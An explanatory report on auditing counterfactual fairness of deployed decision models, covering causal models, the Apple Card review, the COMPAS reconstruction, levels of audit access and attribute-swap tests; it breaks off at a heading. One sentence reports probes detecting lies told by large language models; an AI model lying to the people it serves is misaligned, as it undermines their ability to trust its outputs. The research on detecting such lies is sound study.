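# What observational logs can show about the counterfactual fairness of deployed models

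## What does a counterfactual fairness claim say, and what does a log record?

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, hire a candidate or release a prisoner on parole. A decision meets the standard if the person would have received the same decision had their race, sex or other protected attribute been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term and based it on causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Regulators and outside auditors who want to check whether a deployed system meets this standard often have only an observational log, which records the cases the system handled and the decisions it made, collected without an experiment.

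The New York State Department of Financial Services used such a record to investigate allegations made in 2019 that the Apple Card, a credit card underwritten by Goldman Sachs, treated women worse than men (NYDFS, 2021). A digest by the law firm Orrick, *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021), reports that the department reviewed underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found no unlawful discrimination. FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* reports that women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics" fared comparably. That finding is limited evidence of counterfactual fairness, because a woman's credit characteristics might themselves have been different had she been a man.

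### The loan log

In an invented example, a lender's log holds 1,000 applications, 500 from each of two groups. The protected attribute, A, is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The lender's model uses one input, a default flag that marks anyone with an earlier unpaid debt on file, and approves everyone without the flag.

| | Applicants | No flag (approved) | Flag (declined) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
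| Group 0 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Group 1 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |

The model does not take A as an input, so its counterfactual fairness depends only on whether each of the 1,000 applicants would have had the same flag value in the other group. For example, each of the 200 flagged people in group 1 would still need to have had a flag as a member of group 0.

### Structural causal models and causal graphs

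A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, which state how that variable's value follows from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. For the loan example two equations matter most:

$$W \leftarrow f_W(A, Z, U_W), \qquad \hat{Y} \leftarrow 1 - W.$$

Here W is the flag (1 if present) and Ŷ is the decision (1 for approval). W is a mediator because group membership may influence it and it influences the decision. Z stands for observed confounders, common causes that make two variables move together without either causing the other. The region where someone grew up could be one, if it is related both to group membership and to the chance of falling into debt. $U_W$ covers everything else that affects the flag, such as an illness, a lost job or a clerical error at the credit bureau. The values of all the background factors determine the rest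 through the equations, so in this framework an individual is, in effect, one setting of U.

The decision equation is better known than $f_W$, which represents a period of social history and was not written by anyone. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a deployed predictor as the population's causal model with the decision equation replaced by the predictor, which the lender wrote and can look up.

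A causal graph shows which variables may appear in each equation, but not the equations' form. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from A to W if A may appear in the equation for W. The loan graph is A → W → Ŷ, with arrows from Z where needed and a dashed double-headed arrow wherever an unobserved confounder might link two variables. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, stress that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out a direct influence, whereas an arrow allows for one that may be zero. The loan graph has no arrow directly from A to Ŷ, which would be a strong assumption in most settings but is true here by construction.

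### Seeing, doing and imagining

Questions about such a system come in three kinds. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) calls them seeing, doing and imagining, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Seeing means observing which values occur together. The approval rate among people in group 1, written $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$, is 60%, and we can compute it from the log alone. Doing means asking what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid do(A=1))$ is the approval rate if every applicant belonged to group 1. We compute it by replacing the equation for A with the constant 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged.

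A counterfactual also conditions on what actually happened. $P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow 0}=1 \mid A=1, W=1)$ is the share of flagged group-1 applicants who would have been approved had they belonged to group 0. The terms after the bar give the applicants' actual group and flag, and the subscript gives the hypothetical group.

Observed rates can differ greatly from the rates an intervention would produce. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) illustrates this with a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire and may penalise those who start the year with a weak class. Half the schools are in rich neighbourhoods, where 20% of classes are weak, and half are in poor ones, where 80% are. The system fires 25% of teachers with weak classes in rich neighbourhoods and 1% in poor ones. The overall rate for teachers with weak classes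 is therefore 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8%. The rate for teachers with strong classes is also 5.8%, so the log shows no difference. But if every teacher received a weak class, the neighbourhoods would count equally and the rate would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 25% = 13%, compared with about 4.4% if every teacher received a strong one. This effect doesn't appear in the log because neighbourhood is a confounder.

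### Measures of a population

The simplest fairness measure is the group gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

In the loan log, the gap in approval rates is 20 percentage points. Other authors call this gap total variation or the demographic parity difference, and a model with a gap of zero satisfies demographic parity. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that, under New York City's rule on hiring software, an auditor calculates the impact ratio by dividing a category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. In the loan log, this ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. The gap and the ratio can rank systems differently. Approval rates of 25% and 5% also differ by 20 points, but their ratio is 0.2.

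Both of these belong to the first kind of question. The total effect belongs to the second. It is the difference in approval rates between a world where everyone has A = 0 and a world where everyone has A = 1:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow 0}=1) - P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow 1}=1).$$

It equals the group gap if A shares no common cause with the other variables. In the teacher example it does not.

All three are facts about a population, and a population figure can hide much of what happens to individuals. Makhlouf and colleagues also invent 24 job applicants, 12 women and 12 men, and include a column that no real log has, giving the decision each applicant would have received as a member of the other sex. Five women and five men are hired, so the group gap is zero, but the total effect is 12.5 points in women's favour. Sex decided five of the 24 cases. Two hired women would have been rejected as men,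 two rejected men would have been hired as women, and one rejected woman would have been hired as a man. Four of these cases favour women and one favours men, and the total effect is the difference, three in 24.

Kusner and colleagues argue that average effects are not enough, because a model could discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half, and the average effect would be zero.

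### Counterfactual fairness

Their definition compares a person with the same person. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if, for every combination of values a, w and z that a person might have, every alternative value a′ and every possible decision y,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}=y \mid A=a, W=w, Z=z) = P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}=y \mid A=a, W=w, Z=z).$$

The left side is what actually happens to people with this record, and the right side is what would happen to the same people if A were changed and everything downstream of A changed accordingly.

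With a full causal model, we can compute the right side in three steps. Abduction infers the person's background factors from their record. Action replaces the equation for A with the new value. Prediction runs the remaining equations with those background factors. Suppose W is a numerical risk score with the equation W = A + U, and a person has A = 1 and W = 3. Abduction gives U = 2, and setting A to 0 then gives W = 2. A model that bases its decision on W would treat this person differently in the two worlds, so it fails. A model that uses W − A passes, because W − A equals U, which is 2 in both worlds.

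A model may therefore need the protected attribute as an input to be fair in this sense. Kusner and colleagues prove this for a simplified car insurance example. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices with a linear regression of accidents on car colour alone overcharges members of that race. Adding race to the regression removes this bias and makes the model counterfactually fair.

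The same toy equation shows why comparing similar people is different from testing counterfactual fairness. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have W = 3, but the first has U = 2 and the second has U = 3. The unfair model uses W, so it treats them alike and would pass a matched comparison, while the fair model uses W − A, so it treats them differently and would fail. The Apple Card review matched men and women on credit characteristics, which is a sensible way to look for a direct influence of sex on the decision but does not address any influence that works through those characteristics.

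Kusner and colleagues call counterfactual fairness a property of individuals, but the probabilities in their formula are taken over everyone who shares a record. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, therefore read it as a statement about proportions among applicants who look identical on paper. The distinction between individuals and proportions disappears in the loan log. The model approves every applicant without a flag, so the two probabilities can match only if essentially every unflagged applicant would also have been approved in the other group, and one applicant's loss cannot offset another's gain. The distinction matters again if the model's decisions are partly random. A lender that tossed a fresh coin for each applicant in each world would satisfy the definition, even though many individual decisions would differ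 between worlds. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version that requires the two decisions to be equal with probability 1, but prefer the looser one.

They also tested the definition on survey data from 21,790 American law students. They checked whether two ordinary predictors of first-year grades were counterfactually fair, one that used race and sex and one that ignored them. They assumed that race, sex and an unmeasured trait, "knowledge", produced the students' grades and test scores, then fitted that model and used it to generate a counterfactual version of the data. Both predictors' outputs shifted when race changed, though less for the one that ignored race, and barely moved when sex changed. These results depend on the assumed equations, and the students' records alone would have fitted other equations too.

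Before any calculation, one must also decide what it means to change someone's race or sex. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes this as deciding which counterfactual worlds to consider. Some statisticians hold that only things one could manipulate count as causes. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that one can sometimes meet this requirement by changing the perception of race, for instance by putting a different name on a job application. Kusner and colleagues regard a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each perhaps feasible on its own. In the loan log, if changing A means changing what the lender perceives on the day of the application, the model is automatically fair, since it never uses A. The claim is interesting only if the change happens before the flag arose. The definition requires this reading, because it lets everything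 downstream of A change.

Researchers still dispute how counterfactual fairness relates to the group gap. If A shares no common cause with anything else in the causal model, people in group 1 would have fared on average as group 0 did, had they been in group 0, so a counterfactually fair model must have a gap of zero. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues for this implication and adds that any algorithm with equal rates can be trivially modified to become counterfactually fair, which would make the two ideas basically equivalent. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) takes the opposite view, and Kusner and colleagues had stated only a narrower link, for cases where the record determines the background factors that the predictor uses. Rosenblatt's second claim is of little help to an auditor, because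 the fact that a deployed model could be made fair is no evidence about the decisions it has already made.

### Path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness treats every influence of A on the decision as unfair. The usual counterexample is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women's overall admission rate was lower than men's largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Plečko and Bareinboim model this with simple equations in which being male raises the chance of applying to a science department by λ, applying there raises the chance of admission by β, and being male directly raises the chance of admission by α. The group gap is then α + λβ. The observed gap of 14 points fits both λ = 0.2, β = 0.7 and α = 0, where there is no direct discrimination, and α = 0.14 and β = 0, where all of the gap is direct. An auditor would need the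 admission figures for each department to tell these two cases apart.

Path-specific fairness deals with this by naming a set Π of routes from A to the decision that count as unfair, and applying the counterfactual test to those alone. Write $\hat{Y}_{\Pi\leftarrow a'}$ for the decision a person would receive if A took the value a′ along the routes in Π and kept its actual value a along all others. The requirement is

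$$P(\hat{Y}_{\Pi\leftarrow a'}=y \mid A=a, W=w, Z=z) = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a, W=w, Z=z).$$

If Π contains every route, this is the same as counterfactual fairness. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, hold that an effect of sex through choice of department is not unfair. For Berkeley, Π would therefore contain only the direct arrow, and the university passes with α = 0.

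The mathematics cannot determine which routes belong in Π. Kusner and colleagues also accept the Berkeley route because, they argue, applicants choose their departments freely. Plečko and Bareinboim attribute the same λ to societal pressures, and someone who accepts that explanation might well classify the route as unfair.

Sometimes fair and unfair routes run through the same variable. In a college admissions example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, race affects educational opportunities, which raise test scores through both better preparation and access to test coaching. A college that objects only to the coaching route has to ask what score an applicant would have had with the other group's opportunities but their own preparation, which puts one counterfactual inside another. The loan log has a single route, through the flag. Path-specific fairness differs from full counterfactual fairness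 there only if one splits the part of the route before the flag, for example into real differences in missed payments and errors in credit reporting, and the log has no columns for either.

Wu and colleagues show that most causal notions of fairness can be defined by choosing which people to condition on and which routes to count. The table sorts the notions above by these two choices and also includes the two non-causal measures.

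| Notion | Whom it describes | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Group gap, impact ratio | The population in the log | Every association between A and the decision, causal or not |
| Total effect | The whole population | All causal routes |
| Counterfactual fairness | People who share one record; each single person if the model is deterministic and the record holds all its inputs | All causal routes |
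| Path-specific fairness | A population, a subgroup or people who share one record, depending on what one conditions on | Only the routes judged unfair |

### Identified quantities and bounds

From a log, an auditor can learn at most the distribution of the variables it contains, and can then add assumptions. A quantity is identified if the distribution and the assumptions allow it only one value. By Makhlouf and colleagues' test, a quantity is not identified if two causal models with the same graph generate the same data but give it different values. The group gap is identified without causal assumptions. The total effect in the teacher example is identified because the log records the neighbourhood, which is assumed to be the only confounder. Counterfactual quantities are usually harder to identify because, as Bareinboim and colleagues prove, data of one kind nearly always leave questions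 of the higher kinds undetermined.

A quantity that is not identified may still have bounds, the lowest and highest values compatible with the data and the assumptions. If 60 of 100 surveyed households say they own a car, 30 say they do not and 10 give no answer, the share of owners lies between 60% and 70%. These bounds are sharp, because every whole percentage from 60 to 70 is consistent with the answers received. "Between 50% and 80%" is also true but less informative. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls the tight set the sharp identification region and a looser set that contains it an outer region. An outer region is often much easier to compute, and can be enough when we only need to know whether an effect is above zero.

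Bounds differ from confidence intervals, which shrink as the sample grows. If the survey reached a million households and a tenth of them still did not answer, the bounds would stay ten points apart. Molinari separates identification from sampling error by assuming that the distribution behind the data is known. Any remaining width comes from what the data do not record, and only different data or further assumptions can reduce it.

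### What a log holds and omits

Most logs record the output and at least some of the inputs. The lender's log has the flag, but perhaps not the credit file behind it, where an auditor would look for the reason for the flag. A good log also records the model version. If the lender changed its rule in June and the entries have no version stamp, the log mixes the decisions of two models, and an auditor may attribute to one model a pattern that appears only when their decisions are combined.

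The protected attribute is often missing or incomplete in logs. New York City's rule has auditors use "historical data", meaning data collected while employers used the tool on real candidates, which is a log as this report uses the term. Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144* reproduces the city's example of a disclosure, in which the auditor left 250 people of unknown sex or race out of the calculations.

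Outcomes such as repayment come after the decision and depend on it. The lender can find out whether its 700 approved applicants repaid, but it will never know whether the 300 it declined would have repaid this loan. This problem is known as selective labels. Nilforoshan and colleagues write the outcome with and without a favourable decision as Y(1) and Y(0). A log can contain only one of the two for any one person.

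A log also omits people who never reached the system, because an advertisement did not reach them, a branch clerk sent them away or they expected a refusal. This omission matters a great deal in a log that Kusner and colleagues analyse, the New York police department's records of 38,609 stops of men in 2014. Officers recorded searches, use of force, weapons found and arrests. They arrested 12.1% of the white men they stopped and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men. Both rates cover only men whom officers chose to stop, since the log has no rows for men they let pass. If race influenced that choice, the two groups of stopped men may differ in ways that no column records.

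## What can be learned about the model itself from logs or queries?

We know the loan model's rule completely: it approves everyone without a flag. We don't know why flags are twice as common in group 1 as in group 0. A counterfactual fairness claim depends on both. Let f be the decision rule, the function that turns a person's inputs into a decision, and let $W_{A\leftarrow a'}$ be the value W would have had if the person had belonged to the other group. Their decision in that other world is

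$$\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'} = f(a', W_{A\leftarrow a'}, Z),$$

where Z keeps its value because group membership does not influence it. An auditor therefore needs to know the decision rule and also the upstream influence, meaning the way the protected attribute shaped the inputs. Logs and queries can reveal a great deal about the decision rule, and sometimes all of it.

### Reading the rule off a log

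Suppose a model is deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same decision, and suppose the log holds every input. Each row is then a worked example of the rule. For any combination of inputs x that occurs in the log, f(x) is simply the recorded decision. This takes no causal assumptions, because once we know all the inputs, no unobserved cause can change the output. The loan model has one input with two values, so two rows would reveal the whole rule and the other 998 are redundant. (A lender that randomises some decisions on purpose would also have to log the odds it used.)

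The most common obstacle is hidden inputs, which the model uses but the log omits. Suppose the lender's model also uses the length of a person's credit history, and the log doesn't record it. Some unflagged applicants get a loan and others don't, and the auditor can't see why. If people in group 1 tend to have shorter histories, unflagged members of group 1 will have a lower approval rate than unflagged members of group 0. A model that used group membership directly could produce the same pattern. Two rows with identical recorded inputs and different decisions suggest that an input is missing. But a log without such rows may still be incomplete, since a hidden input can happen to vary with a recorded one.

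The unrecorded rule change described earlier can cause similar confusion. Suppose that from June the lender also approved people with a flag. Of the 100 flagged applicants in group 0, 80 applied after the change, and of the 200 in group 1, only 40 did. Without version stamps, the log would show that the lender approved 80% of flagged applicants in group 0 and 20% in group 1. An auditor would probably conclude that the model used group membership, although neither version did.

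Even a complete log of a single version doesn't show how the model treats combinations of inputs that never occurred. Suppose the model also takes income, and every flagged applicant in the log earned less than $30,000. The rule "decline anyone with a flag" fits every row, and so does "decline anyone with a flag who earns less than $30,000". The two rules differ only for flagged people with higher incomes, but a counterfactual question may be about such a person. An unflagged applicant in group 0 who earns $50,000 might have been flagged if they had been in group 1 with the same income, and the log doesn't show what the model would have decided then. When the inputs are numbers with many possible values, nearly every row is unique, so the auditor has to assume that the rule behaves predictably between the observed points, which would be wrong if a hard cut-off fell between two of them.

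### The COMPAS reconstruction

Real logs often have several of these problems at once. COMPAS is a commercial tool used across the US criminal justice system to score the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the calculation secret. In 2016 ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to recover the formula from ProPublica's data combined with probation records from the county clerk's office.

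Northpointe's documentation describes the raw score for violent crime as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, their age at first arrest and three subscales (history of violence, history of noncompliance, and work and education). Age has a negative weight, so older people score lower. The documentation doesn't give the weights or the method for combining questionnaire answers into subscales. Public records supplied 11 of the 26 questionnaire items used for the violence score, but only 4 of the 26 used for a second score for crime in general. They supplied none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

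Even the number of inputs to the model was unclear to outsiders. Rudin and colleagues describe COMPAS as based on up to 137 variables, the same figure earlier researchers had used. COMPAS's developer, now called equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

With so many answers missing, ordinary regression is unreliable. If younger defendants also tend to give worse answers about work, a regression without those answers will attribute some of the answers' effect to age. Rudin and colleagues criticise several earlier reconstructions for this reason. Their method uses only the lowest score at each age. They assume that the score is a sum of separate terms and that only the two age variables can lower it. They also assume that at almost every age the data include someone with a first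 arrest at their current age and the lowest possible result on every subscale. That person's score would then reflect only the effect of age. If the documentation were right, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line when plotted against age.

The floor of each score falls with age along a bent line. For the general score, it drops by 0.056 points a year up to the age of about 33, by 0.033 points a year from there to about 50, and by 0.021 points a year after that. The line for the violence score bends more sharply, dropping by 0.205 points a year before the age of about 22 and by 0.026 points a year after about 48. The researchers fitted each line to data from about 100 people with no known criminal history.

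This method works even if the missing answers are correlated with age, provided that its assumptions hold. The doubtful assumption is that somebody at each age has the lowest possible score on work and education. Few 18-year-olds have finished their education and found steady work. If all of them score some points on that subscale, the floor at 18 includes those points, and part of the bend comes from the questionnaire. Rudin and colleagues could not check this without the 12 missing answers. They acknowledge that they can't verify their hypotheses without the company's help, and that a formula with a straight-line age term might still produce bent scores in practice.

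They then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict what was left. Criminal history predicted it surprisingly badly. Adding race reduced the typical error of their linear model for the general score only slightly, from 0.573 to 0.562, and more flexible models improved by similar amounts. They therefore hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, given age and criminal history. ProPublica had found a large race effect in a regression that sorted ages into three broad bins, and Rudin and colleagues got the same result when they repeated it. They attribute the effect to the bins, because Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants, and younger people within a bin score higher. The race coefficient could therefore include part of the effect of age even if the formula ignored race.

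I think the criticism of ProPublica's regression is stronger than the evidence that race matters little, because a steady difference between groups can have only a small effect on prediction error. If half the defendants scored 0.22 points higher than otherwise similar people in the other half, knowing which half each person belonged to would cut an error of 0.573 to 0.562, the drop Rudin and colleagues observed. For defendants under 33, about four years of age changes the score by the same 0.22 points. The data don't establish that such a difference exists, and if it does, the missing answers about work and education might explain it. In separate work, Rudin and two coauthors expressed this uncertainty more directly by searching all the models that approximate COMPAS well for those that rely on race most and least.

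The conclusion about race also changed between versions. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrote in the abstract of an earlier draft with the same title that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race". The published abstract adds "other than through age and criminal history". Counterfactual fairness depends on the indirect effects of race that this phrase sets aside. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, race affects the score through criminal history, even if the formula treats two people with the same history identically.

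The reconstruction also revealed a problem that more complete records might not fix. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible violence score. Rudin and colleagues argue that the documented formula could not produce this score from correct inputs, so somebody probably entered his history wrongly or left it out. If so, the public record of his inputs differs from what the model received, and an auditor who relies on that record will infer the wrong rule. They also describe Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He later found the mistake but couldn't show that it had changed his score, although one run of the model with the corrected answer would have shown whether it had.

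### From records to full internals

Query access lets an auditor submit chosen inputs and see the outputs. The auditor can therefore test combinations of inputs that never occurred in the logs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish query access from several deeper forms of access. The table adds access to records alone as the lowest level.

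| Access | What the auditor can do | What it adds to knowledge of the decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | Read past inputs and decisions | The rule at combinations that occurred |
| Query access, or black-box | Submit chosen inputs and see the outputs | The rule at any combination the auditor submits |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as probabilities | How close a decision was to going the other way |
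| White-box | Inspect, run and retrain the full model | The complete rule and how the model computes it |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, documentation, training data and internal test results | How the firm built the model and uses it |

Researchers disagree about how much of this an audit needs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that query access is the necessary minimum. They point out that access to a model's training data, training procedure or basic design leaves many different models possible. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness, so only tests of the finished model give evidence about the system that people face. Queries can also cover situations that have not arisen yet, and they reveal fewer trade secrets than access to the model's internals would.

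Casper and colleagues argue that queries are not enough. A modern AI system accepts so many inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction, and the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A system might pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have objectionable biases in its reasoning. In 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

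The two positions are compatible, since Cen and Alur also say that query access is not always sufficient. An auditor cannot learn from queries what the developers intended, for example, which often matters in law. The two papers disagree mostly about the default. Whether queries are enough to learn the decision rule depends a lot on the size of the model's input. A lending model with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible combinations, and an auditor could submit all of them in an afternoon. The auditor would then learn nothing more from the weights about which inputs lead to which decisions. An auditor cannot submit every possible input to a model that reads whole CVs, so Casper and colleagues' objection applies fully to such a model. At every level of access, an audited firm may supply evidence that does not represent how its system treats people in practice.

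### How much do extra queries and access help?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied the dispute quantitatively in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They trained 1,650 small neural networks on synthetic data with five inputs, including a binary protected attribute. By rewarding or penalising unequal treatment during training, they produced networks with a wide range of group gaps. They then built a second kind of network, a probe, to act as the auditor by estimating a model's group gap from a batch of queries and the model's responses. They trained the probe on 1,155 models whose gaps they had already measured and tested it on 253 others.

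They varied the number of queries in a batch (4 to 100), the size of the probe (500 to 200,000 adjustable parameters), and the level of access (from the bare decision to all of the model's hidden layers). More access cut the average error in the estimated gap by only 1 to 3 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more queries cut it by 4 to 10 points as long as the probe was reasonably large. They explain that a group gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

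The order changed for other questions. A probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer was slightly better at detecting lies by large language models than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers.

These results support using query access to measure group gaps, but a real auditor doesn't have 1,155 similar models with known gaps to learn from, and Goyal and colleagues present their framework as a tool for researchers in controlled settings. More importantly for this report, they measure group gaps, which compare different people. They don't examine what would have happened to the same person in the other group, so their finding that access matters little does not carry over to counterfactual fairness.

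Other work from 2026 aims to reach an answer with fewer queries. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, let the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A regulator sets a tolerance δ for the group gap, which was 5 percentage points in their experiments. After t queries, the auditor computes

$$\Lambda_t = \log \frac{\sup_{|p_0-p_1|>\delta} L_t(p_0,p_1)}{\sup_{|p_0-p_1|\le\delta} L_t(p_0,p_1)}.$$

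$L_t(p_0,p_1)$ is the likelihood of the decisions seen so far if the two groups' true approval rates were $p_0$ and $p_1$. The numerator uses the best-fitting pair of rates that breaks the limit, and the denominator uses the best-fitting pair that respects it. The audit reports a violation if $\Lambda_t$ reaches about 2.77 and compliance if it falls to about −1.56. Otherwise it continues, up to 4,000 queries.

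They tested the audit on neural networks they had trained to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. With a true gap of 17 points, the audit needed 191 queries on average. With a gap of 9 points it needed 2,349, and a quarter of the runs were inconclusive. The hardest cases used equal opportunity, a measure that compares the groups only among people who actually earn more than $50,000. In those cases the true gaps were about 8 points, and between 70% and 80% of the runs were inconclusive.

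In the case with the 9-point gap, access to the model's logits, the raw numbers behind its probabilities, cut the average number of queries from 2,349 to 708. However, the logit audit tests a different quantity, the gap between the groups' average logits, against a separate threshold, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues describe these versions as proxy audits. Some of the saving may come from this quantity being easier to test, so the result may not contradict the small benefit from access that Goyal and colleagues found.

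An auditor can also use fewer queries by choosing them well. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates a gap in AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a toxic comment, above a randomly chosen negative one. Its method trains two stand-in models that match all the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and the other with the smallest. It then queries the audited model on the texts where these two disagree most. On a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method reached an average error of 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for stratified random sampling. On a commercial language model that guessed occupations from biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748.

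The interval between the two stand-in models shrinks toward zero as the auditor collects answers, whereas bounds on a quantity that is not identified would stay apart however many queries the auditor made. Using fewer queries still matters in practice because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, auditors have to repeat their work when a system changes.

All three studies measure group gaps, which depend on who applies as well as on the rule. The auditor therefore needs a realistic sample of people to submit to the model, and an observational log is a natural place to get one.

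### Tests that change the attribute

Queries also allow a test that looks much closer to counterfactual fairness. In an attribute-swap test, the auditor submits a person's record, changes the protected attribute, leaves everything else alone and submits it again. If the decision changes, the model uses the attribute directly. Written out, the test compares the actual decision f(a, w, z) with

$$f(a', w, z), \quad \text{whereas counterfactual fairness requires} \quad f(a', W_{A\leftarrow a'}, z).$$

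The swap test keeps W at its actual value. Counterfactual fairness lets W change along with A.

Because of this difference, an unfair model can pass the swap test and a fair one can fail it. In the earlier toy equation W = A + U, suppose a person has A = 1 and W = 3. A model that scores by W gives this person a 3 before and after the swap, so it passes, although W was shown earlier to be counterfactually unfair. A model that scores by W − A, which is counterfactually fair, fails because its score changes from 2 to 3. In the loan example there is nothing to swap, because the model never uses A.

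The swap test does fully answer the narrower question of whether a model meets path-specific fairness when the direct arrow from A to the decision is the only route judged unfair. The requirement is then that f(a′, w, z) equals f(a, w, z), which is what the test checks. An auditor who accepts that every indirect route is legitimate needs only query access for this check, but the queries do not help to justify that view.

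A paired-application test applies the same idea to the firm's whole decision process, including any staff who read the applications. Without needing the firm's cooperation, the auditor sends an employer or lender two applications that match in every relevant respect except for a signal of the protected attribute, such as the applicant's name, and compares the responses over many pairs. The test measures the effect of the attribute as perceived on the day of the application. A name can also suggest other things, such as social class, so the measured effect isn't purely one of race or sex. The method is hard to use on a model like our lender's, because an invented applicant has no file at the credit bureau. It also excludes any influence that the attribute had on qualifications, since the auditor gives both applicants the same ones.

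Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, extends the swap test from one attribute to a list of inputs. The auditor divides the inputs into protected attributes and their close proxies on one side, and "merit" inputs such as education and weekly hours on the other. The method resets everything on the protected list to an advantaged group's values, keeps the merit inputs fixed and scores the applicant again. The result is

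$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{P\to 0}),$$

where s is the model's score and $x_{P\to 0}$ is the record after the reset. This takes two queries per decision. The method flags a decision if the reset moves the score across the pass mark.

Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system, so the experiments use two simple models trained for the purpose. One uses US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, which stands in for advancing in a hiring process. The other uses the Broward County records. In the census data, the reset changed 8.0% of decisions. Rejections turned into advances in 0.9% of all decisions, so the other 7.1% must have been advances that turned into rejections.

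In the census experiment, men's scores fell by 7.5 points on average, which is strange because a reset to advantaged values should leave advantaged applicants roughly where they were. In the Broward County data, white defendants' scores did not move at all, as expected. The census experiment may therefore have used a different baseline from the one the paper describes, and I would not rely on the size of its shifts.

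Ranking decisions by the size of Δ identified the "biased" ones with an AUC of 0.963. But the paper defines a biased decision as one that the same reset changes, so a high AUC is close to guaranteed and isn't evidence that the method finds decisions that are unfair by any independent standard.

Barach reports the most useful result as a limitation. Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449 and the ratio for non-white applicants from 0.386 to 0.582. Both ratios are still far below 0.8, the level US regulators use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact. The remaining disparity comes through merit inputs such as hours worked. Counterfactual fairness depends on whether a woman in the data would have worked more paid hours had she been a man, but the method holds her hours fixed. Barach acknowledges this, describing the audit as "model based, not causal".

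Moving hours worked onto the protected list would not fix the problem, because the reset would then give every applicant the same number of hours, while a counterfactual requires the number this particular woman would have worked. In the toy equation, this is like setting W to the same value for everyone, which erases the individual differences in U.

### What unlimited queries leave open

Knowing the decision rule is sometimes enough. Suppose the lender also approved anyone with a guarantor, whether or not they had a flag, and group membership had no influence on who had a guarantor. Querying the model with and without the flag would return an approval both times for each of these applicants. The model would then be counterfactually fair to them whatever caused the flags, because changing the flag could not change the decision. More generally, a model is counterfactually fair to everybody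 if it uses only inputs that the protected attribute cannot influence. An auditor can use queries to find out which inputs a model uses, but has to argue separately that the attribute does not influence them.

In the actual loan model, the flag alone determines every decision. If the auditor removes the flag for one of the 200 declined applicants in group 1 and resubmits the record, the model approves it, which confirms how the rule treats an unflagged record. The query doesn't show whether this applicant would have been unflagged as a member of group 0. That depends on $f_W$, the equation that produced the flag. The lender's model takes the flag as an input and doesn't contain $f_W$, so the auditor wouldn't find the answer in its source code or weights either.

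## Why can more data not settle the claim?

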